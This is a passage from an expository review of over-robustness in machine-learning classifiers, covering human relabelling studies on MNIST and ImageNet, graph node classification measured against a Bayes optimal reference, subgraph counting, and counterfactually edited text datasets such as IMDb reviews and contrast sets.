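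| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
| ℓ∞ training | 0% / 56%* | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16%* |
| ℓ2 training | 40% / 27%* | 1% / 5%* | 0% / 19%* |

An asterisk marks a change outside the limits the defence was designed for. The designers made no claim, for instance, that the model trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 would be robust to changes of 0.4 or to pixels turning from black to white. Tramèr and colleagues therefore don't count those results as successful attacks on the defence, although the model's answers are still wrong.

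In all three columns, every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended model did. Among the defended models, Binary-ABS had the highest conventional robustness to ℓ0 changes but agreed with people more often than two less robust models. The ℓ∞-trained model had no ℓ0 robustness, yet its agreement was still 24 points below the undefended model's. The table is therefore better evidence that defended and undefended models differ than that agreement declines steadily as robustness increases.

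Binary-ABS scores low because it thresholds its input at 0.5, which protects it from small noise but also erases the change of digit. After an ℓ∞ change of 0.4, the new strokes have pixel values of 0.4 and the old ones 0.6. Thresholding turns the new strokes black and the old ones white, which restores the original digit almost exactly. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this in the 2019 version with a 1 and a 4 that people easily tell apart but that become identical after thresholding.

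The model may have switched to a third digit, so a disagreement isn't always an over-robust example. In the 2019 version, every wrong answer was the original label. The 2020 version reports only that the model missed the new label, so its disagreement rates are only upper limits on the rate of over-robust examples in these sets.

### The model certified at 87 per cent

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the model certified to be at least 87 per cent accurate under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, using all 100 of the program's images at 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. The model gave the original label for 96 images, in line with the proof. It agreed with people on 63 per cent, although the paper's introduction gives 60 per cent. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12 per cent.

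A classifier that always repeated the original label would get exactly these agreement rates, because people kept that label on 63 of the program's 100 images and on 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The 63 per cent therefore overstates how well the model handles changed digits. The model gave a different label from the original on only four images. Since it agreed with people on 63 images in total, it can have matched people's new digit on at most two of the 37 they relabelled.

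The certificate can even establish over-robustness without running the model. If the model provably answers 3 everywhere within 0.4 of an image, any change within 0.4 that makes people read a 5 is an over-robust example. The proof covers at least 87 per cent of test images, and a person with an image editor changed the digit in 88 per cent of a sample of 50. If both rates hold across the test set, at least 75 per cent of images are in both groups, and for each of these the model is guaranteed to give a wrong answer to some altered digit that people can read. The 88 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 76 to 94 per cent, so the guaranteed share could be as low as 63 per cent.

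### How much a few dozen images can show

The sets of relabelled images are small, so the agreement rates are uncertain. These are 95 per cent confidence intervals for some of them, calculated by Wilson's method:

| Result | Correct answers | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ℓ0 | 44 of 55 | 68–88% |
| ℓ0 Sparse, ℓ0 | 21 of 55 | 27–51% |
| Undefended, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 7 of 21 | 17–55% |
| ℓ∞ training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0 of 21 | 0–15% |
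| Undefended, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 19 of 37 | 36–67% |
| Binary-ABS, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 3 of 37 | 3–21% |

The gap between 80 and 38 per cent is too large to be explained by which images happened to be in the set. Both models saw the same 55 images, so the comparison depends only on the images that exactly one model got right. In the case least favourable to the finding, there were 45 such images, and the undefended model was right on 34 of them. A fair coin tossed 45 times would give a split that uneven less than once in a thousand attempts. At 0.3, the difference between 7 and 0 correct answers is weaker evidence, since chance would give a split that uneven about once in 64 attempts.

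These calculations don't allow for the choice of undefended network, which matters a great deal. In the 2019 version, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54 per cent of the ℓ0 images, less than ABS (58 per cent) and the ℓ∞-trained model (56 per cent). On the ℓ∞ images, it scored 0 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the later version. The ℓ0 scores of all five defended models are identical in both versions, so the images were probably the same and the baseline network different. The baseline's ℓ0 score differs by 26 points between the versions, more than the 22 points that separate ABS from the undefended model in the later table.

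A second experiment by Tramèr and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained networks of one design against ℓ∞ changes of increasing size, from 0 to 0.4. As the training budget grew, conventional robustness rose and agreement with people on the relabelled digits fell. They found the same pattern on the ℓ0 images with a series of networks trained under an ℓ1 limit, which bounds the sum of all the changes. Raising that limit from 5 to 15 increased conventional robustness at 25 pixels from 41 to 65 per cent. Since only the training budget varied within each series, this is better evidence that adversarial training itself causes the loss of agreement.

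In the series, over-robustness also extended to larger perturbations than the robustness that training aims for. A network trained at 0.2 had a conventional robust accuracy of 6 per cent at 0.3 and zero at 0.4. Yet at those sizes it kept its answer on relabelled digits more often than an undefended network did. It therefore changed its answer under attack, and kept its answer when the digit had changed, more often than expected from its training budget.

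The undefended model agreed with people on only 33 per cent of the relabelled images at 0.3, compared with 51 per cent at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this difference to how the images were selected. People relabelled every image in both sets, but the alterations in the 0.3 set were smaller and so less likely to change a model's prediction. That set contains only the 21 images for which a small alteration was enough to change the label people gave. The 0.4 set is larger and includes digits with more visible alterations.

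Counting errors per 100 starting images removes the paradox. The undefended model missed 14 of the 21 new labels at 0.3 and 18 of the 37 at 0.4, so it made more errors at the larger budget even though it missed a smaller proportion of the relabelled images. The ℓ∞-trained model missed 21 at 0.3 and 31 at 0.4. Errors per 100 starting images are also closer to the over-robust risk, which averages over all inputs, not just those whose label the search changed.

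### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large changes. A budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. The researchers expected the same errors to appear on other images once models became robust at larger budgets. MNIST also has peculiarities that may exaggerate the effect. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally. If the pixels are purely black or white and the threshold for brightness is 0.5, an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 can't alter that number. A model can rely on such a feature and score well on the test set while ignoring the digit's shape.

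Altering photographs also requires a different method. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, blended photographs with examples from another class, much as the MNIST program does, and found that small blends had no effect on what people reported. Changes designed using a robust network had a far greater effect.

The experiment used nine groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and crabs, and four versions of ResNet50. One was a standard network, and the other three were trained against ℓ2 changes of size 1, 3 or 10. Each network guided a search for image changes that would make it give a different answer. People then saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine groups.

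About 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category when images were changed within an ℓ2 limit of 30, using the network trained at a limit of 3. When the search aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Changes made using the standard network barely affected people's answers. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the brief display doesn't seem to explain the result.

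An ℓ2 size of 30 is small compared with the usual distance between two photographs, but large for a robustness test. Changing each of the 150,528 colour values in these pictures by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 12. The limit of 30 was two and a half times that, and ten times the budget used to train the network. The 60 per cent is a share of answers rather than images, so it could mean that everyone saw the new category in 60 per cent of the pictures, or that 60 per cent of people saw it in each one. In the second case, no picture would pass a 70 per cent threshold.

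Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start. People needed changes about twice as large before their answers shifted as often as the network's. On these photographs, the robust network still tended to change its answer too early, the opposite of the error on MNIST. But the researchers searched for changes that alter a network's prediction, which was bound to favour that error.

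At the usual budget of 8/255, the evidence is thinner. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images, but they base this on a handful of raters. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases for a classifier that combines its predictions from several resolutions of an image. An attack within 8/255 turned a house into what both the model and most people called a road, and a sea into what they called a mountain. These examples show that the usual budget can change what people see. The note describes such cases as not infrequent but gives no rate. A standard test would count the model's new answer as a failure in both examples, although most people gave the same answer.

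The largest recent human study of robust ImageNet models, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), set no perturbation budget. It used four models trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and generated images on which two of them disagreed. A search adjusted an image generator's inputs until one model was confident of, say, "lion" and the other of "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 images.

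Each model agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the images made to target it, which is about chance. The majority view of the other raters predicted a person's answer 85 to 87 per cent of the time. The models' average of about 50 per cent follows from the design, because the two models targeted by each image always chose opposite labels, so exactly one of them agreed with each person. The informative result is that no model did clearly better than the others. A model that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86 per cent, and the others would have scored less.

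Images made so that other models would disagree about them give a fairer comparison. On these, the four models agreed with people 65 to 72 per cent of the time. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the images, agreed with individual people on an average of 67.3 per cent of the images, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3 per cent. The generated images have no clean original, so the disagreements are neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. But they show that robust models and people draw class boundaries in different places, in a region where training against small changes does not directly guide a model.

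Reznik and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with images designed to make a robust model and a standard one disagree. People tended to agree with the robust model on those images, but more often with the undefended model on the relabelled digits. These findings are compatible because a search for any disagreement can exploit the standard model's sensitivity to meaningless changes, while Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit itself, so a robust model's insensitivity led to errors.

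Across the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between agreement with people and model size, clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. But with only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so they could have missed a moderate relation in either direction.

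## Measuring on graphs, with the optimal classifier as the reference

People can read an altered digit, but nobody can tell which class a paper belongs to by looking at an altered network of several thousand citations. Tests on graphs therefore need a reference other than human judgment. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from a known distribution so they could use the Bayes optimal classifier as the reference.

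### The block model

Node classification predicts a node's class from its features and its edges to other nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the features describe their words, the edges are citations and the classes are topics. Attackers usually add or remove edges, so the budget is the number of edges they may change.

The contextual stochastic block model generates such a graph in three steps:

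1. Give each node one of two classes with equal probability.
2. Draw the node's features from a normal distribution centred on its class's mean. The two means are K standard deviations apart.
3. Go through all pairs of nodes and join each pair by an edge with a probability of 0.63 per cent if the classes match and 0.15 per cent if they differ.

In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each node has on average 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other. Gosch and colleagues chose the probabilities to match Cora, a common benchmark citation network. They trained each classifier on a graph, then added a new node by the same three steps and had the classifier predict its class. For every value of K they used ten graphs and 1,000 new nodes per graph.

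K determines how much the features reveal about a node's class. The best classifier that uses only the features correctly classifies 50.8 per cent of new nodes at K = 0.1, 68.4 per cent at K = 1 and 99.3 per cent at K = 5. The best classifier that uses only the edges gets 89.8 per cent right at any K. The Bayes optimal classifier uses both and gets 91.7 per cent right at K = 1. For the other 8.3 per cent of nodes, the most likely class is not the one drawn in step 1. "True label" here means the most likely class.

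### One Bayes decision

The Bayes optimal classifier adds up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely one class is than the other. A neighbour of class A adds ln(0.63/0.15) = 1.44 in favour of A, and a neighbour of class B subtracts the same amount. A missing edge is also evidence, but each one shifts the log-odds by only about 0.005, and these shifts nearly cancel because roughly half the missing edges lead to each class. The features add K²/2 on average in favour of the node's own class, with a standard deviation of K. At K = 1 the average is 0.5, about a third of the effect of one edge.

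Take a node of class A at K = 1 with average features, three neighbours of class A and one of class B. Its log-odds are 3 × 1.44 − 1.44 + 0.5 = 3.38, so A is about 29 times as likely as B. Now an attacker adds edges to nodes of class B:

| Added edges | Log-odds for A | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | A |
| 1 | 1.94 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | A |
| 3 | −0.94 | B |

The third added edge changes the true label, although the node still has all its original neighbours. A classifier that predicts A after three edges are added is over-robust.

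Removing an edge to a class-A node lowers the log-odds by the same 1.44. Gosch and colleagues prove that adding different-class edges and removing same-class edges, in any order, flips the true label with the fewest edge changes. The choice of class-B node doesn't matter, because the probability of an edge depends only on the classes of the two nodes it connects.

### How often an allowed change alters the label

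Gosch and colleagues connected the target nodes to as many new neighbours of a different class as each budget allowed. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed. A node's degree is its number of edges.

| Allowed changes | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
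| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The log-odds explain the large step between the last two rows. If a node has only same-class neighbours, adding an equal number of different-class neighbours cancels their contribution, so the label depends only on the features. Two more edges shift the log-odds by 2.88 towards the other class, and at K = 1 the features outweigh that for only about one node in a hundred. At K = 5 the features contribute 12.5 on average, as much as nearly nine edges, so few labels change.

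These budgets are small by the standards of the field. Many attacks have a global budget, such as 5 per cent of all edges. On Cora, which has 5,278 edges, that allows 263 changes, and an attacker can make dozens of them at one node.

Requiring the altered graph to have a similar distribution of degrees does not prevent the label from changing, though some researchers have used it for that purpose. Suppose one edge joins two nodes of class A and another joins two nodes of class B. An attacker can replace them with two edges that each join an A to a B. All four nodes keep their degree, but each loses a same-class neighbour and gains a different-class one, which lowers its log-odds by 2.88. Gosch and colleagues also tried the requirement in experiments on a second type of random graph, in which a few nodes have very many edges, and it made almost no difference to the over-robustness they measured.

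### From single nodes to a score

A score for a whole graph has to combine nodes of different degree. Gosch and colleagues count how many changes a prediction withstands under a given attack, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. They do this in three ways:

- R(f) counts every change that the prediction withstands. This is conventional robustness.
- R(f, g) stops counting when the true label changes. This is semantics-aware robustness.
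- R(g) counts the changes that the true label itself withstands, which is the most that R(f, g) can be.

Two ratios follow. The share of conventional robustness that lies beyond the true-label boundary is

R-over = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f),

and the share of the achievable robustness that the classifier reaches is

R-adv = R(f, g) / R(g).

A good classifier has a low R-over and a high R-adv. To get a single number, Gosch and colleagues take the harmonic mean of 1 − R-over and R-adv, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The mean equals 1 only if both quantities are 1, and it is low if either is low.

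Here is the calculation for two nodes:

| Node | Degree | Changes the prediction withstands | Changes the true label withstands | Counted in R(f, g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

R(f) is the average of 4/2 and 2/4, which is 1.25. R(f, g) is the average of 1/2 and 2/4, or 0.5, and R(g) is the average of 1/2 and 3/4, or 0.625. So R-over is 1 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.6, and R-adv is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The harmonic mean of 1 − R-over and R-adv is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.53. The classifier is over-robust at u, where its prediction stays the same for three changes too many. It also has an adversarial example at v, where its prediction flips one change too early.

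R-over is a share of the measured robustness, not of the nodes, so in the example it is 60 per cent although only half the nodes are over-robust. Dividing by the degree gives low-degree nodes more influence, since the three surplus changes at u would have counted half as much at v. Nodes without edges are excluded.

R-adv needs R-over beside it, because a classifier that never changes its answer has a perfect R-adv of 1.

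### Why a weak attack finds more

An attack that changes the prediction by altering as few edges as possible is useful for finding adversarial examples but badly suited to finding over-robust ones. If the prediction changes after one edge is altered and the true label would have changed after three, the attack stops before it reaches the point where the true label changes.

To find over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues therefore use a deliberately weak attack, which joins the target to the different-class nodes whose features are most like its own. Each of these edges moves the true label by 1.44, as much as any other different-class edge. But graph neural networks, the standard models for this task, combine a node's features with those of its neighbours, so a new neighbour from class B with features typical of class A does little to change the network's answer from A.

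A real attacker might want this. Gosch and colleagues give the example of someone who takes over an ordinary social network account, uses it for malicious activity and hopes the system keeps classifying it as ordinary.

They ran the weak attack both with and without a budget. A budget equal to the node's degree makes the test comparable to those in the literature, but the search often ends before the prediction changes. Without a budget, the attack continues until the prediction changes. For the class-A node above, the unlimited attack would cross the true-label boundary at the third edge and might cross the prediction boundary at, say, the ninth. It would then find both boundaries of the disagreement region from a single starting point, while the bounded attack would find only the nearer one. In the unlimited runs, all the graph neural networks kept their predictions well past the true-label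 boundary.

### How much of the robustness was over-robustness

The table gives R-over at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages features over neighbours with fixed weights, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights. APPNP makes a prediction for each node, then spreads it along the edges. GraphSAGE is another widely used design. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) uses only each node's own features. Nettack, an established strong attack, chooses edges by their effect on a simplified stand-in network.

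| Model | Weak attack | Weak attack, with label propagation | Nettack | Nettack, with label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3% | 20.9% | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 20.5% | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| APPNP | 30.1% | 22.0% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| MLP | 35.6% | 14.8% | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7% | – | 5.4% | – |

The MLP withstands every edge change, so its R(f) is exactly 1 with this budget, and no model can be more over-robust at any single node. Under the weak attack, the GCN's R-over of 30.3 per cent is close to the MLP's 35.6, although the GCN uses the edges. Poor training does not seem to fully explain this. The GCN reached only 71.5 per cent accuracy at this K, where 90.3 was possible, but at K = 2 its accuracy was 90.8 per cent against a possible 94.7, and its R-over was still 14.1 per cent, compared with 19.3 for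 the MLP. At K = 5, where edges hardly matter, R-over fell to 0.4 per cent.

Label propagation, a much older method, spreads known labels along the edges. Each node holds a score for every class. In each round, a node's new scores are α times a degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' scores plus 1 − α times its own starting scores, where α is between 0 and 1. Nodes with a known label start with a score of 1 for that class. When the method runs after a neural network, the other nodes start with the network's predicted probabilities.

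Suppose the network gives a new node a probability of 0.8 for class A, but three of its four neighbours have the known label B. If all five nodes have degree 4 and α is 0.7, the score for A after one round is 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.415, and the score for B is 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.585, so the predicted class changes from A to B.

This step lowered R-over for every model in the table. At K = 0.5 it also raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5 to 86.1 per cent. Gosch and colleagues conclude that it reduces over-robustness without lowering accuracy. That is true where the edges carry much of the information, but at K = 3 and above the GCN's accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

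The success of label propagation also affects how to interpret the GCN's 30.3 per cent. The reference g uses the classes of the new node's neighbours, which are available because the training graph is fully labelled. The graph neural networks are trained on those labels but receive only features and edges when they classify the new node. At K = 0.1, features carry almost no information about a neighbour's class, so a network without the labels has little basis for detecting that an added neighbour belongs to the other class. Part of the measured over-robustness therefore comes from this missing information and would probably remain even if the networks used their inputs perfectly. It is still an error relative to the labelled graph, and Gosch and colleagues treat the missing labels as a limitation of the networks.

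### When the correction changes a ranking

For the same GCN and the same K, R-over varies widely with the attack. At K = 0.5, it is 30.3 per cent under the weak attack and 29.2 per cent with random different-class edges. It is 16.9 per cent under SGA and 11.4 per cent under Nettack, which both use a stand-in network, and 7.6 per cent under GR-BCD, which computes gradients on the tested model itself. At K = 2, it is 14.1 per cent under the weak attack and 0.6 per cent under GR-BCD.

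A low R-over under a strong attack therefore does not show that a model follows changes in the true label, because strong attacks find directions in which the prediction changes early. The weak attack finds other directions, in which the prediction changes too late. R-over depends on both the model and the attack, so a published value is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

Conventional scores can rank defences in the wrong order, depending on the attack. Under Nettack and GR-BCD, the conventional score R(f) gave the same order as R-adv, except for some models with nearly equal scores. With random different-class edges, the order changed a great deal. Conventional robustness ranked label propagation last by a wide margin at every K, but by R-adv it was the most robust method at K = 0.5 and below, and competitive at K = 1. Its conventional score was low because it changed its prediction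 when the true label changed, as it often does under a weak attack. The two scores also gave different orders under SGA, which is somewhat weaker than Nettack.

Gosch and colleagues conclude that strong attacks adapted to the model make conventional robustness a fair proxy where no reference exists. But the proxy probably gets worse as defences improve. A model that withstood all of Nettack's changes within the degree budget would behave like the MLP, whose R-over under Nettack was 28.4 per cent at K = 1. No graph neural network ranked first by the harmonic mean. Depending on K, the best model was label propagation, the MLP followed by label propagation, or the MLP alone.

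Gosch and colleagues end by asking which kind of robustness graph defences improve. Answering this requires a measure with a reference classifier. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) define a graph model's adversarial risk without one, as the largest distance between its outputs on the clean and the altered graph, averaged over graphs. They prove an upper limit on this risk that shrinks when the network starts training with smaller weights and trains for fewer rounds. Starting with weights of zero would give the lowest limit, but they warn that the network would then learn badly. Under their definition, a network that responds less to added edges counts as more robust, whether or not those edges change the true label.

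### Real citation networks

No one knows the distribution behind a real citation network, so the R-over of a model on real data is unknown. Gosch and colleagues could only count how many edges it took to change a prediction. On Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers in seven classes, they connected a paper to papers from one other class, starting with those most similar in features, until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that originally had a single edge, the median number of added edges was more than ten.

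On the block model with K up to 3, changing a node's true label takes, on average, no more edge changes than the node has edges. If Cora-ML is similar, a paper with one citation should not keep its label after gaining ten links to papers in other classes, and much of the GCN's robustness is over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust quarter of its predictions are over-robust.

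The conjecture depends on how informative the papers' words are. At K = 5 on the block model, a node with average features and one same-class neighbour has log-odds of 12.5 + 1.44 = 13.94, so its true label stays the same through nine added edges and changes with the tenth. If the words on Cora-ML identify the topic that well, the GCN is right to keep its prediction through about nine added edges. Label propagation, which ignores the words, reached 84.0 per cent accuracy on Cora-ML, compared with 87.1 for the GCN. The edges evidently contain most of the information needed to classify the papers, but the words might too. Testing a model that uses only the words would have helped to decide this.

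Adding label propagation to the GCN left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.7 per cent, but substantially reduced the number of added edges its predictions withstood. The same happened on three other citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and in a more realistic setting where only 20 papers per class had labels for training. In that setting, papers with one edge withstood more than 40 added edges on average when the tester chose the new class that required the most. Gosch and colleagues call these results strong evidence that label propagation reduces over-robustness on real graphs. The drop in robustness is well documented, but without a reference classifier nobody can tell how much of the lost robustness lay beyond the point where the true label changes.

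### Counting subgraphs, where the answer is exact

For some graph tasks, an algorithm can compute the correct answer for any graph, so the reference doesn't depend on how the graph was generated. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Campi, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) uses one such task, in which the model has to count how often a small pattern, such as a triangle, occurs in a graph.

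An attack tries thousands of edge changes, and recounting the whole graph after each would be slow. But changing an edge can affect only patterns that contain both of its ends, all of which lie nearby. For triangles, recounting among one end's direct neighbours is enough. The new total is the old total plus the change in the local count.

The model's output may not be a whole number, so Campi and colleagues round it. They count an altered graph as an adversarial example if the rounded output is right for the clean graph but wrong for the altered one, and the error before rounding has more than doubled. The last condition excludes clean graphs on which the output was already close to rounding to the wrong number.

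This definition compares the model's output with the count in the altered graph, so it covers both kinds of error. Suppose a graph has five triangles and the model outputs 5.1. An attacker removes an edge that belonged to two of them, leaving three. If the model still outputs 5.1, its error has risen from 0.1 to 2.1, and Campi and colleagues count this as an adversarial example. For classifiers, this would be called an over-robust example. The researchers also ran a restricted attack that allows only changes that preserve the count, which finds adversarial examples in the usual sense.

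They tested two architectures designed to count patterns that ordinary graph neural networks provably cannot. In theory, PPGN can count patterns of three nodes and I²-GNN patterns of four. The graphs had 30 nodes, and the budgets ran from 1 to 25 per cent of the average number of edges. Each score below summarises how often the attacks succeeded over all budgets, on graphs that the model had counted correctly. A score of 1 means that every attack succeeded even with the smallest budget. A 4-cycle is a ring of four nodes, and a chordal cycle is a 4-cycle with one diagonal.

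| Pattern | PPGN, any change | PPGN, count kept | I²-GNN, any change | I²-GNN, count kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 4-cycle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Chordal cycle | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

On four-node patterns, both models fail often even when the true count stays the same, so many of these errors are ordinary adversarial examples. On triangles, however, I²-GNN's average error was only 0.007 triangles on unaltered test graphs, and the restricted attack, which preserves the true count, found no adversarial examples at any budget. Under that attack alone, the model would have seemed perfectly robust. Its errors appeared only when the attack could change the number of triangles.

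These errors are not necessarily over-robustness. The model may have kept the old count or moved to a wrong new one, and Campi and colleagues do not report the two cases separately. Subtracting one column from the other would not separate them either, because the unrestricted attack keeps whichever altered graph gives the largest error. A tester could easily separate them by recording whether the rounded output changed in each successful attack.

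## Measuring on text and image questions, with small edits that change the answer

A tester can limit how many pixels or edges change, but no distance measure seems to be of much use for text. In a film review, replacing "worst" with "best" can reverse the verdict, while rewriting half the sentences may leave it unchanged. Researchers therefore ask a person to make the smallest edit that changes the right answer, and test the model on both versions. The edit serves as the reference, and any edited version on which the model repeats its correct original answer is an over-robust example.

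### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to make counterfactual edits to IMDb film reviews. Workers had to revise each review to fit the opposite verdict, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars to 8 and the "worst" scene to the "wildest". Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it. The researchers inspected every revised review and rejected about 2 per cent, either as spam or because the verdict had not changed.

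They trained several classifiers on original reviews only, then tested them on 488 original reviews and their revised versions. The support vector machine and naive Bayes classifiers weigh individual words, the Bi-LSTM reads the words in order, and BERT is a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revised reviews |
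|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1,707 | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 1,707 | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,707 | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 19,000 | 84.3% | 42.8% |

The word-based classifiers had learned that "horror" suggests a bad review and "romantic" a good one. A worker who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one has no reason to remove the word "horror", so a classifier that relies on it tends to give the same answer as before. Naive Bayes got less than 50 per cent of the revised reviews right, which is worse than guessing between the two labels, so its errors can't all come from the revised reviews being harder to judge.

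BERT lost only about 5 points on reviews, but far more when it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. After training on 500,000 sentence pairs, it was 90.4 per cent accurate on the original pairs, 74.3 per cent when workers had revised the second sentence, and 54.3 per cent when they had revised the first.

### Counting pairs instead of answers

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to ten datasets. A contrast set is a group of inputs that are close to an original input but usually have a different correct answer. The formal definition uses a distance to define closeness, but in practice experts judge which edits are small. Contrast consistency is the share of these sets in which the model answers every input correctly, including the original.

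Take five film reviews, each with one edited version:

| Pair | Right answers, original / edited | Model's answers, original / edited | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good / bad | good / bad | yes |
| 2 | bad / good | bad / good | yes |
| 3 | good / bad | good / bad | yes |
| 4 | good / bad | good / good | no |
| 5 | bad / good | good / good | no |

The model gets eight of ten answers right, for 80 per cent accuracy, but it gets both answers right in only three of five pairs, for 60 per cent consistency. If both mistakes had been in the same pair, consistency would also have been 80 per cent. A model that gives every review the same verdict would have 50 per cent accuracy and zero consistency, and one that guesses at random would have about 25 per cent consistency.

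Only pair 4 contains an over-robust example, because in pair 5 the model was already wrong about the original. Subtracting consistency from accuracy on the originals gives the share of pairs like pair 4, in which the model was right before the edit and wrong after it. Here that share is 80 − 60 = 20 per cent.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets themselves, without looking at a model's answers, because the edits might otherwise target one model's peculiarities. Most edits took one to three minutes. The table shows the results for six of the ten datasets, each with a model at or near the best of its time.

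| Dataset and task | Edits per original | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a review good or bad? | 1 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 1 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 1 | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 1.7 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
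| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

On IMDb, the model classified 93.8 − 77.8 = 16 per cent of the reviews correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. Since there are only two labels, the wrong answer must be the original label, so these are all over-robust examples.

The figure for UD English is about 47 per cent. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words belong to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". The model's consistency of 17.3 per cent is lower than the 25 per cent expected from choosing between the two words at random. Its choices evidently depended mostly on the words "demanded talks with" and little on what followed. A parser of the same design had scored 95.7 per cent on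 a standard benchmark, where such cases are too rare to affect the score much.

Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets 64 per cent of pairs entirely right but only 33 per cent of sets of five. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same sets. The models in the table are several generations old, so their scores don't show how current language models would do.

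### Searching for changes that the model ignores

A contrast set contains only a few edits, and a model that passes them might still fail on others. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) used a program to search for failures. They call a model undersensitive if a change in meaning should alter its prediction but doesn't. Their models read a passage and a question, and either pick an answer from the passage or report that it contains none.

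The program replaces names in the question with other names of the same type, so that the passage should no longer contain the answer. It searches for a replacement that makes the model give its original answer with a higher probability than before. In one passage, the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98 per cent when asked for the fort's new name, and 99 per cent when asked for Robert Oppenheimer's new name.

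With up to six replacements and 256 candidate names at each step, the search succeeded on 54.7 per cent of questions for BERT and 34.5 per cent for RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. Questions that the model had classified as unanswerable before any replacement did not count.

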